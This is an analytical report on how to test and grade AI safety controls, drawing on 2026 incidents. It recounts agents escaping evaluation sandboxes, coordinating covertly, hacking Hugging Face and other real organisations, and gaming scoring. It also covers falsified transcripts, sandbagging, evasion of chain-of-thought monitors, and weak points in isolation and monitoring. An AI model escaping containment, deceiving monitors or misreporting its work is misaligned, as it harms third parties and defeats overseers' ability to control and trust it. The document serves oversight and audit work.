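A control that passes 60 trials without a failure could still fail one time in 21. Whether that matters depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose customers send a model 10 million requests a day and one in 100,000, or 100 a day, is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. A classifier that misses 1% of these attempts lets through about one a day, while one that misses 1 in 10,000 lets through about one every 100 days. To support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a miss. Each trial must be a realistic dangerous request that an expert has written or at least checked.

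The formula works well for security controls that leave a complete record. Suppose a developer granted access to model weights 1,200 times last year, and a tester draws 60 grants at random and finds that each had two approvals. She can estimate that the failure rate is below 5%. But 5% of 1,200 is 60 improper grants, and a thief needs only one. Since software can check all 1,200 grants against the approvals, she should use it for that and sample only the parts that need human judgment.

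The tester has to start from the storage system's log of who read the weight files and check that each read was approved. If she starts from the approvals instead, she will miss anyone who copied the weights without asking for approval.

### Opponents, updates and models that notice a test

The formula assumes random trials, but an attacker does not choose his attempts at random. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts. A tester who makes 300 random attempts has a 5% chance of seeing no failure, so an attacker who makes the same attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. He will probably do better, because he learns from each refusal and can reuse any weakness he finds. Once he has found one, the average failure rate over all the requests people might send matters little compared with how long it took him to find it.

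Some of OpenAI's reported results account for repeated attempts. In tests with the security company Gray Swan, attackers hid instructions in material that a model reads while working. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5% for Astra, averaged across the behaviours tested, and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, Astra's 8.5% would be about 0.6% per attempt, a figure that would make the same model look much safer. Even the 8.5% may be too low for an attacker who studies Astra itself, because the test used a fixed set of attacks that people had collected earlier in 2026, and such an attacker may find better ones.

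A second assumption is that the control stays the same. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to patch new weaknesses. This is good practice, but it means that trials run on different days test different versions of the control. If a tester spreads 30,000 clean trials evenly over 30 daily versions, each version gets only 1,000. That bounds each version's failure rate at 0.3%, rather than the 0.01% that 30,000 clean trials of a single version would support. The tester can pool the trials only if there are grounds to think that no update made the control worse.

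Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype classifier that withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38%, and Anthropic reported that it was similarly robust on synthetic evaluations. Because the human red-teaming tested the prototype, it is evidence about the more usable updated version only to the extent that synthetic evaluations can substitute for determined human attackers.

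A company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms and to different groups of customers. The GovAI report therefore recommends judging whether the safeguards are adequate for each major configuration rather than once per model.

The last assumption is that whatever is being tested behaves the same way when it is not being tested. This holds for a door lock, but a reviewer who knows that an auditor is in the room may act differently, and so may a model that recognises a test. Running more trials does not help. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, 30,000 clean trials only give a very precise estimate of its behaviour in tests. The problem is worst for controls that consist of the model's own conduct, such as its refusals, and smallest for controls outside the model, such as a blocked network connection. Clymer and colleagues list among the assumptions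 of their argument that the model's behaviour in the evaluation must represent its behaviour in use.

After its models attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It planted a second, easier target in the infrastructure around each exercise, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. OpenAI warns that zero attacks on two planted services in unusually hard exercises is limited evidence about other tasks. Six days after publication, it expanded the warning, asking readers to weigh such results alongside its findings on the model's awareness of evaluations. The difference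 between the two models is evidence of improvement, but it does not support an upper bound on how often Astra would overstep in ordinary work.

### Red teams and bounties

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests developers' safeguards and publishes advice on how to test them. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps, of which testing is the third. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. It then describes the safeguards it plans to use, which may restrict what the system will do, restrict who can reach it, or keep the other safeguards effective over time. Next, it gathers evidence, and third parties should either gather some of it or assess what the developer has gathered. The last two steps are a plan for regular reassessment and a decision on whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Stating the requirements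 first guards against running the tests and then deciding that whatever the safeguards achieved was the goal.

Expert red-teaming supplies most of the evidence on misuse safeguards. Red-teamers adapt to what the model does, whereas a benchmark is a fixed set of questions. OpenAI uses both fixed and adaptive tests, with automated attackers. Half the prompts in its fixed set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so that Astra could not score well merely because its training had covered that attacker's style. In the adaptive test, Astra passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran both tests without its production classifiers, so the results cover only one layer of safeguards and are weak evidence of what unsafe help a customer could get.

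Clymer and colleagues measure the effort needed to get harmful requests answered, rather than the number of successes. Threat experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to the harm. Each red-teamer then tries to get them answered, and the developer grades every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give with no safeguards. Plotting requests answered against hours spent gives a curve for each red-teamer. A curve that is still near zero after 100 hours helps someone judge whether a novice would give up, whereas a success rate of 0.6% does not.

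If the developer keeps banning red-teamers' accounts, the red-teamers spend their time opening new ones and learn little about the classifier. Under this method, the developer instead leaves the accounts open, tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds to their recorded hours the time they would have needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get round the identity checks. This division of labour is sensible, but it reintroduces the danger of testing layers separately, because the added hours are accurate only if someone good at evading the classifier is no better than average at getting accounts.

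The reliability of any such curve depends on the red-teamers who produce it. Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers who are on average more competent than the novices in question, with comparable resources and a real incentive to succeed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers go further and give testers at least the means they expect an adversary to have, sometimes including the model's weights or higher limits on the number of requests. A safeguard that withstands these testers has passed a hard test, but if they break it, the developer still has to work out whether anyone without their privileges could have done the same. The Forum also notes that internal teams know the system well but may share the organisation's blind spots, while specialist outside firms bring experience from several companies.

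*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports one of the larger published red-teaming campaigns. The system tested combines an external classifier with a linear probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and takes very little compute. The probe runs on every exchange and flags about 5.5% of them for the larger classifier, according to the United Nations University article *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. The same article puts the campaign at 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. The red team had eight target questions, and no attack got answers to all eight that were comparable in detail to those of an undefended model. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic and used a fortieth of the compute of Anthropic's baseline classifier.

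The refusal rate is as important a part of the result as the hours of red-teaming, because a classifier that blocked every request would also have withstood the red team. At 10 million requests a day, a 0.05% rate means 5,000 refusals, presumably nearly all of harmless requests. A developer can tolerate that, but a 5% rate would put it under pressure to switch the classifier off for its best customers.

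It is harder to say what the campaign shows about robustness. The 198,000 attempts were neither random nor independent, so the formula does not apply. If they had been both, and none had succeeded, it would put the failure rate below 1 in 66,000. At about 114 attempts an hour, many must have been small variations on one another, so the hours are a better measure of the evidence than the number of attempts. The number of people also matters, since 200 people with a day each will try a wider range of ideas than five people with a year.

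The test also defined success strictly, so an attack that got full answers to only seven of the eight questions would not have counted. This definition suits the threat of a novice who needs help at every step better than that of a trained biologist who is stuck on one. The result shows only that a skilled team failed to find a general way past this version of the system in the time it had. This is considerable evidence that the system would stop a novice, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a patient expert.

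Developers can keep searching for weaknesses after release by paying outsiders to report them through bug bounties. The Frontier Model Forum describes programmes with set rewards, a defined scope and a procedure for verifying claims. If no reports arrive in a month, there may have been nothing to find, or the reward may have been too small. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer also monitor the black market for jailbreaks and buy working ones whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay. They define a novice as someone with less than $30,000, so the going price is a rough measure of how well the safeguards work.

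### Testing monitors and the people who respond

A monitor's log is misleading because it contains what the monitor caught and nothing it missed. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that, over about five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions in which agents wrote code inside the company. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, and none reached the highest level. These figures could come from a monitor that catches everything in a company where little goes wrong, or from one that misses nine violations in ten.

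OpenAI found that the monitor worked consistently better than relying on employees to report problems. This is encouraging, but neither count would include a violation that both the employees and the monitor missed.

A tester can measure a monitor's detection rate by planting violations, so that she knows how many there were. If she adds 300 staged violations to a month of ordinary traffic and the monitor flags 270, it caught 90% of them. If it also flagged 45 real violations that month, there were probably about 50, and it missed five. Both the rate and the estimate depend on the staged violations resembling the real ones. Testers plant what they can imagine, and the monitor's builders have probably imagined the same things, so the true rate is likely to be lower. Many of the alerts at OpenAI came from this kind of deliberate red-teaming. The number of staged violations that raised no alert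 would be more useful than the number that did.

The tester should also count false alarms. If a monitor raises 6,000 alerts a month and only 315 concern a violation, staged or real, reviewers will find nothing in about 19 out of 20 and will eventually stop reading them closely.

An incident drill also tests the people who respond. The tester stages a serious violation at an inconvenient hour, say 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and tells nobody on duty. She records when the alert arrived, when someone read it, when a person with authority decided to act and when the agent stopped. The timing has to start at the violation, whereas OpenAI's 30-minute target starts at detection. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related exercise in which one team attacks the safeguards while another defends and watches for attacks. But the defenders usually know that the exercise is under way, so it is a better test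 of their skill than of whether anyone would respond to an unexpected alert.

Gomez and colleagues, in their work on internal audit, favour system-level audits for controls over logs, access and the protection of weights. They argue that these audits examine controls in live operation and that conventional IT and security auditors can do much of the work. The auditor can sample access grants as in the earlier example, check that logs capture the interactions they should, and try the login of someone who has left. Many developers already hold security certificates, but anyone who relies on one should check what the examiner tested. One version of the SOC 2 report, which is common in the software industry, covers the design of controls on a single date, while another also covers their operation over a period.

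### Retesting after a change

When a control needs retesting depends more on events than on the time since the last test. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists events that should prompt a new round of testing. Some are changes the developer makes, such as letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data). Others happen elsewhere, such as the release of new software for running agents or the discovery of a new way to bypass safeguards. A developer that retests only after its own changes will miss these outside events.

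A new model effectively changes the safeguards, even if the developer hasn't modified them. Linear probes read a model's internal activity, so the developer generally has to retrain them for each new version, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. Gomez and colleagues cite a major model release roughly every 110 days. At that pace, the results of an annual test would describe a probe that the developer had since replaced two or three times.

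The easiest retest is a regression test, in which the developer tries every attack that worked before. OpenAI did this with Astra, using jailbreaks from earlier periods of testing, and added new rounds of automated red-teaming. It needed both because passing a regression test shows only that old weaknesses are still closed, and a developer that has trained its model on those attacks should expect to pass.

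Tests can also be faulty. Nineteen days after publishing Astra's results, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Those scores were unrelated to catastrophic risk, but the same kind of mistake in a safeguard test could go unnoticed for much longer if it made the safeguard look good. Before relying on a clean result, a tester can run the same test with the safeguard switched off, and if the system still passes, the test is faulty.

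### When the monitored model changes

Astra is also the clearest recent case of a control that weakened because the model it monitors changed. Models of this kind write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering or acting, and OpenAI has another model check it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, reported that Astra's "monitorability" was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better able to control what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. Forkast, a news site, gives the scores for this ability as 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

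OpenAI tested its monitoring of Astra under two sets of conditions, according to the system card quoted in the commentary *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*. In one, testers left the model's signals unaltered and measured how much its reasoning revealed about its misbehaviour. In the other, they gave it an incentive to evade the monitor. With that incentive, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations (sandbagging) without being detected, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text.

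In its overview, OpenAI adds that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra violates restrictions less often than Sol overall. This fairly qualifies the evasion results, but it does not explain the decline in monitorability, which also appeared in the standard tests without that instruction. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's description of the decrease as "substantial".

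The finding also affects evidence that looks favourable. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and, judging by the chain of thought, flagged serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as with Sol. If Astra puts less incriminating material in its chain of thought, some of the drop may come from worse visibility rather than better conduct. Other tests, which measured what the model did, also favour Astra, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

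Investigators also lose evidence when a model's reasoning is harder to read. An expert quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) said that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together the July attack on Hugging Face. Forkast links Astra's less legible reasoning to a change in architecture. Several experts who spoke to Fortune were less sure that the change had made Astra itself harder to monitor, and worried more that other developers would copy it.

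Sandbagging is the most troublesome problem in testing controls. OpenAI wrote in the system card that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", as the news site Transformer reported. A model that sandbagged during a monitorability test could also mislead the testers. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already underperforming on safety work it disliked. This has not been established, and the possibility of sandbagging casts doubt on the tests that would normally settle the question.

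OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. Testers can already use records that the model does not write, such as logs of network activity, file access and executed commands. These would show an agent leaving its permitted environment whatever its reasoning contained, but they would not expose sandbagging, because a model that fails a task on purpose can leave the same log as one that could not do it.

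## Grading control failures, with the incidents of 2026 as test cases

When a tester finds that a control failed, someone has to decide how much the failure matters. Financial auditors choose among three grades, which determine who has to hear about the failure and whether the company can still call its controls effective.

### Three grades and two questions

The PCAOB's standard AS 2201 sorts control failures into three grades. The lowest is a deficiency, which exists when the design or operation of a control does not let staff, in the normal course of their work, prevent an error or detect it in time. The highest is a material weakness, which leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will not be prevented or detected in time. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve the attention of the people who oversee financial reporting.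 The auditor reports every deficiency to management in writing, and the two higher grades to the audit committee as well. Only a material weakness requires an adverse opinion.

The auditor grades a control failure by how likely it is that an error gets past the controls and how large that error could be. Accounting rules class uncertain events as probable, reasonably possible or remote, and any likelihood above remote counts. The auditor does not have to estimate a percentage. For size, she considers all the money exposed to the failure, even if errors have affected little of it.

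A weakness can therefore be material before it has done any harm. The borrowed login, for example, could be a material weakness even though all four invoices were genuine. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor who finds no errors in the accounts cannot conclude from that alone that a control works, and has to test it directly. Several small failures can add up to a material weakness if they affect the same account.

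A compensating control, which catches what the failed control lets through, can lower the grade, but only if it is precise enough to stop a material error. In an example from the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which AS 2201 replaced, nobody investigates large differences between the accounts of companies in the same group. The PCAOB grades this as a material weakness because the transactions are often large, errors have been frequent, and no other control makes up for the gap.

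### What "material" could mean for catastrophic risk

The grades themselves carry over to an AI developer with little change. One possible translation is:

| Grade | Meaning for an AI developer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control does not let staff or systems prevent an unwanted event or catch it in time | The control's owner and senior management must know |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but serious enough to concern those who oversee safety | The board's safety committee must also know |
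| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a serious harm gets through | Executives cannot sign that the controls were effective |

The rules for compensating controls need to be stricter in AI safety than in financial reporting. Suppose a company leaves its warehouse unlocked but counts its stock every month. For financial reporting, the count compensates for the missing lock because it reveals any theft, so the accounts are correct even though the stolen goods are gone. In AI safety the loss itself is what matters, so a detective control compensates only if someone can act on what it detects before the harm becomes irreversible.

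The likelihood threshold should also fall as the possible harm gets worse. An accountant can reasonably ignore remote possibilities, but a 1% chance of an event that kills 10,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths.

The largest gap is that nobody has agreed on a measure of "material". Financial auditors ask what would influence a reasonable investor, and they often start from a percentage of profit. An AI developer could use the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's framework, which covers harms such as thousands of deaths. But a developer's controls could fail badly and often without anyone being able to show that the failures had exposed the world to harm on that scale. A much lower threshold would be any unauthorised action by a model that compromises someone else's systems. Such an action is fairly easy to recognise, and the developer cannot undo it alone. This threshold is crude,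 since it puts a brief intrusion and a large theft in the same category, but it is the more useful of the two for the cases of 2026, as long as readers do not take a material weakness in this sense as proof that a catastrophe was close.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off its usual cyber safeguards so they would not hide what the models could do, which left isolation as the main protection. Each agent worked in its own container, with no direct route to the internet and no approved way to contact other agents. It could get software only through an internal package store.

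According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the agents used the store to leave each other messages, exploited previously unknown flaws in it to escape isolation and reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercise was scored so that they could cheat on it.

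The separation between agents was poorly designed because OpenAI had given them a shared login to the store, which let them exchange messages without hacking anything. The barrier to the internet was also poorly designed, because it depended on a service that the agents could reach and that could send requests outside. OpenAI had monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but this control was largely missing from research work.

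OpenAI's alarms did go off, but its staff did not do enough about them:

- On May 26, agents reached the internet through the store. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the hacking evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
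- On July 5, after the store had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared login from new work.
- On July 7, OpenAI resumed the evaluations. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight, Universal Time.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them. In audit terms, the monitoring operated but the response was deficient.

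Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access, and it concerned a later episode inside OpenAI's systems. In the roughly five and a half hours between the alert and the time responders began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of the machine running their container. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20. The PCAOB treats it as a sign of material weakness if the auditor finds a material error that the company's own controls would have missed, and a victim discovering the breach first is a close equivalent.

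Under the lower threshold, OpenAI had a material weakness by May 26 at the latest. By then, agents skilled at hacking, with their safeguards off, had already found a way out of their isolation. The same day, in unrelated work, other agents used strangers' exposed logins to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no connection between that episode and the July breach, but the episode showed, more than six weeks before the breach, that OpenAI's agents would use other people's accounts to pursue their goals. Under OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, the grade is still undecided. The published accounts do not trace a route from these agents to thousands of deaths, but they give little reason to think the isolation would have held if such a route had existed.

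OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have flagged the attack. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with its products' instructions and surrounding software. Both points are relevant to the risk from customers' use of the models, but they do not lower the grade of the July failure, because a control that the company has switched off cannot compensate for the failure of another.

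The repair of July 5 and 6 is an example of remediation without an adequate retest. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed, so the control passed three times. Even if the attempts had been random, three passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, by the formula for clean samples. The PCAOB expects a new control to run long enough for the auditor to test both its design and its operation, but OpenAI restarted the evaluations a day after the rebuild.

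The remediation OpenAI announced in August is much broader. High-risk work must run inside virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, and OpenAI is extending the monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation. It has also changed the default that failed in June. If staff who receive an urgent alert cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. OpenAI was still developing several other parts, including a tool for halting evaluations across the company and the rules on which behaviour staff must escalate.

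OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The August report gives no test results for the new isolation, and the outside investigators did not examine the remediation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The account of the missed signals in May and most of June therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

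Some of the records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI, however, says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. Anyone grading the incident would want to resolve that difference before relying on the transcripts.

### Anthropic's models on the open internet

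OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The exercises ran in an environment built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

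In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model attacked that company instead, reaching several hundred rows of its data. In another, the model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure.

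The sealed environment, the control meant to contain the models, was not operating, so the models did not have to break through anything. There was no check that would have revealed the open connection, and no real-time monitoring of these runs. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It had been strengthening its security since April and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this effort had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Its map of risks to controls evidently omitted the test environments.

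None of Anthropic's or its partner's controls detected the intrusions as they happened. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day, about three months after the earliest. It notified the three organisations on July 27. When it published its account on July 30, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The review also missed an incident, because Anthropic's method for collecting the 141,006 runs it searched left out a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found these transcripts and identified a fourth incident, from January. Its September assessment describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the session apparently ended only when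 the model had used up its allowance of tokens, the units of text it processes. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar or greater severity. As with access to model weights, a tester's search will miss anything left off the list it starts from.

Anthropic also had a material weakness under the lower threshold. An environment for testing hacking skills had an open connection to the internet, most of the other safeguards were off, and nobody who could intervene was watching.

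Anthropic's September assessment supports this grade because it shows that the model's own judgement could not be relied on as a compensating control. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and took some comfort that its most recent model had stopped once it realised the target was real. When Anthropic later reran the models from various points in the transcripts, that same model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, kept taking offensive actions when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have relied on what the models said to make such strong claims about what they believed.

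The remediation put several controls in place of one. A classifier now blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has asked partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the network settings before every evaluation, to let the model try to escape under close supervision first, and to confirm that each task has a solution. The instructions must also prohibit the model from using the internet; previously they only stated that it had no access. Evaluations have resumed with these measures in place, although Anthropic's review of its own test environments found several other misconfigurations that the company was still fixing. Models had used these misconfigurations but had not compromised anything outside the test environments.

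Anthropic did retest some of these controls and published the results, including a failure. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Its new offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the environment as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. This matters for grading because a monitor that relies on the model's account of its situation is a poor backup control when that account is wrong.

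In a simulated version of the same exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. An environment that relied on the newer models not to take such actions would still have a material weakness.

### The Medicare portal and the September training run

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the government on September 10. Ten days later, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's network filtering. The known facts are not enough to grade either case.

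The Medicare case involves containment and notification, which need separate grades. Detection took at least a month. How the agents got in determines whether the containment control was missing, badly designed or not operating, and the possible harm depends on what they could see. The failure might be a deficiency if they reached only pages that any visitor can open, but it would be a material weakness if they could read patients' records without permission, even if they never opened one.

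Notification is easier to assess. OpenAI told the government at least ten days, and possibly almost six weeks, after learning of the access. Early notice lets the victim change passwords and check for damage. OpenAI's plan of August 26 still listed decisions about notifying affected parties among the responsibilities the company had to clarify, which suggests that it had no dependable control over notification that summer. A board committee would want to know that, so a significant deficiency seems the lowest defensible grade. A higher one would be justified if the delay left sensitive data exposed.

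The September training run came 25 days after OpenAI published its plan. A filter was in place, so either it was badly designed for the route the agent used or it was not operating properly on that run. If the run already had the two promised layers of network isolation, the agent got past at least part of the repaired design; if not, the repair was incomplete. In either case, OpenAI could not have considered the July weakness closed on September 20.

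The severity of the September failure in itself depends on what the agent could reach beyond the filter and how soon someone stopped it. A quick alert would be some evidence that detection had improved since July, even though prevention had failed again. OpenAI's August plan is at best a general remedy for both cases. Closing each finding would require repairing the specific route and showing in a test that the repair holds.

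### Would an ordinary test have found these failures?

Someone could object that this assessment relies on hindsight, because earlier alerts look like warnings and missing checks look negligent once the breach is known. OpenAI says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". It also describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between the models.

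A fair way to address the objection is to ask what a competent tester would have found in the spring of 2026, using existing audit methods and without knowing what would happen that summer.

A tester would have found Anthropic's open connection by trying to reach an outside address from inside the supposedly sealed environment. Reading transcripts at random would have been far less effective, because the three incidents disclosed in July involved only six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. A random sample of 300 runs would have contained none of those six about 99% of the time. Anthropic lists careful checking of internet access beforehand among the measures that would have helped.

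She would also have found that OpenAI's agents could communicate with each other. A walkthrough would have shown that they shared a login, and a tester could have confirmed the problem by writing a file to the store from one container and opening it from another. Agents had been writing files to the store since April 20.

Testing could have only partly addressed the problem of impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The exercise's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. A tester can confirm that a task is possible by running a known solution, but without one, repeated failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible. The tester could still have kept the doubtful tasks out of a run with the safeguards off.

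The response to the June 27 alert is partly understandable, because signs of hacking are normal in an evaluation that asks models to hack, and responders may have seen many harmless alerts. But the responders had already found that agents were using the store to communicate and to move through the network, neither of which was part of the exercise. An incident drill or a second review of dismissed alerts could have shown beforehand that on-call staff were inclined to let such a run continue. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training programme, where reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged environments as false alarms.

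An ordinary test would probably not have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package store. It didn't need to, because a tester could have worked out that any such flaw would let agents reach the internet. A supervised escape attempt before the July restart might also have found the specific route, since agents found one within about a day of resuming work. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in that round of evaluations, and a small trial could have missed it.

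The hindsight objection is strongest against criticism of how the companies tested the models' behaviour. Few people would have thought to test whether hundreds of agents would organise themselves to cheat. Anthropic had never run an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. These failures justify new tests, but it would be harsh to grade a company's earlier testing as deficient for not including them.

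Hindsight can also make a company's controls look better than they are. When a developer reports that its new monitor would have caught an old incident, it has only run a regression test, which is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident. Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would still have failed is more informative, because the monitor would have failed even though Anthropic already knew about the incident.

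The objection will also be weaker for future failures. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. A company that now runs a hacking evaluation without checking the network connection can no longer treat an escape as a remote possibility.

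## Safety cases: the argument that the controls are enough

Every control at an AI developer can pass its tests while the system remains unsafe. The developer may have left a risk out of its map, as Anthropic evidently did with its test environments. Several controls may share a weakness, as in the misuse calculation, or each may meet a target that is too low for the risk. Testing controls one at a time reveals none of these problems. Someone therefore has to argue in writing that the controls together are enough, so that others can check the argument for flaws.

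A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and regulations of 1992 required it for offshore energy installations. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the method to AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the risk is not unacceptable. Completing such an argument requires a limit on residual risk, which most published frameworks lack.

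### The parts of the argument

Safety engineers use a few ordinary words in fixed senses:

- A claim is a statement that can turn out to be true or false, such as "no customer can reach the model without passing through the classifier".
- An argument is the reasoning that connects a claim to the smaller claims or the evidence beneath it.
- Evidence is a record of something observed, such as a test result or an access log.
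- An assumption is something the author takes to be true without showing it.
- A defeater is a reason that would undo the argument, either because it shows that a claim is false or because it breaks the link between the evidence and the claim.

Suppose a classifier blocks all 300 requests in a test, and it then emerges that the developer had trained it on those same requests. The classifier may still be excellent, but the test is no longer evidence of that.

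Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In the most common style, Goal Structuring Notation, a rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram holds the reasoning that divides the claim into smaller ones, and a circle at the bottom points to the evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

Drawing the argument makes a missing step easier to notice. Feakins and colleagues object to one AI safety case template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no step explaining why the evidence supports it. A model's failure on 40 hacking exercises supports the claim only if the exercises cover the relevant kinds of attack and the testers got the model's best performance. An author who has to write out that step will probably notice both conditions.

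### A safety case for the misuse example

In the misuse example, a model's refusals, a classifier and an account check stand between a malicious user and help with a pathogen. The developer's top claim could be that, from January to March, customers' use of this version of the model adds less to the chance of a deadly outbreak than the company's limit allows. Three sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
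|---|---|---|
| All three controls cover every customer route to the model | A comparison of the model's request log with the classifier's log and the account records | The request log is complete |
| Together, the controls let through no more than 1% of attempts | Separate tests, in which the refusals let through 10%, the classifier 20% and the account check 30% | The controls fail independently |
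| At a success rate of 1%, the added chance of an outbreak stays below the limit | Experts' estimates of how many people would try, how often, and how far the help would take them | A user gets only a few attempts before losing the account |

If all three sub-claims hold, the top claim follows, but it covers only customers, not theft of the model's weights. The assumption about accounts matters because a user who could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

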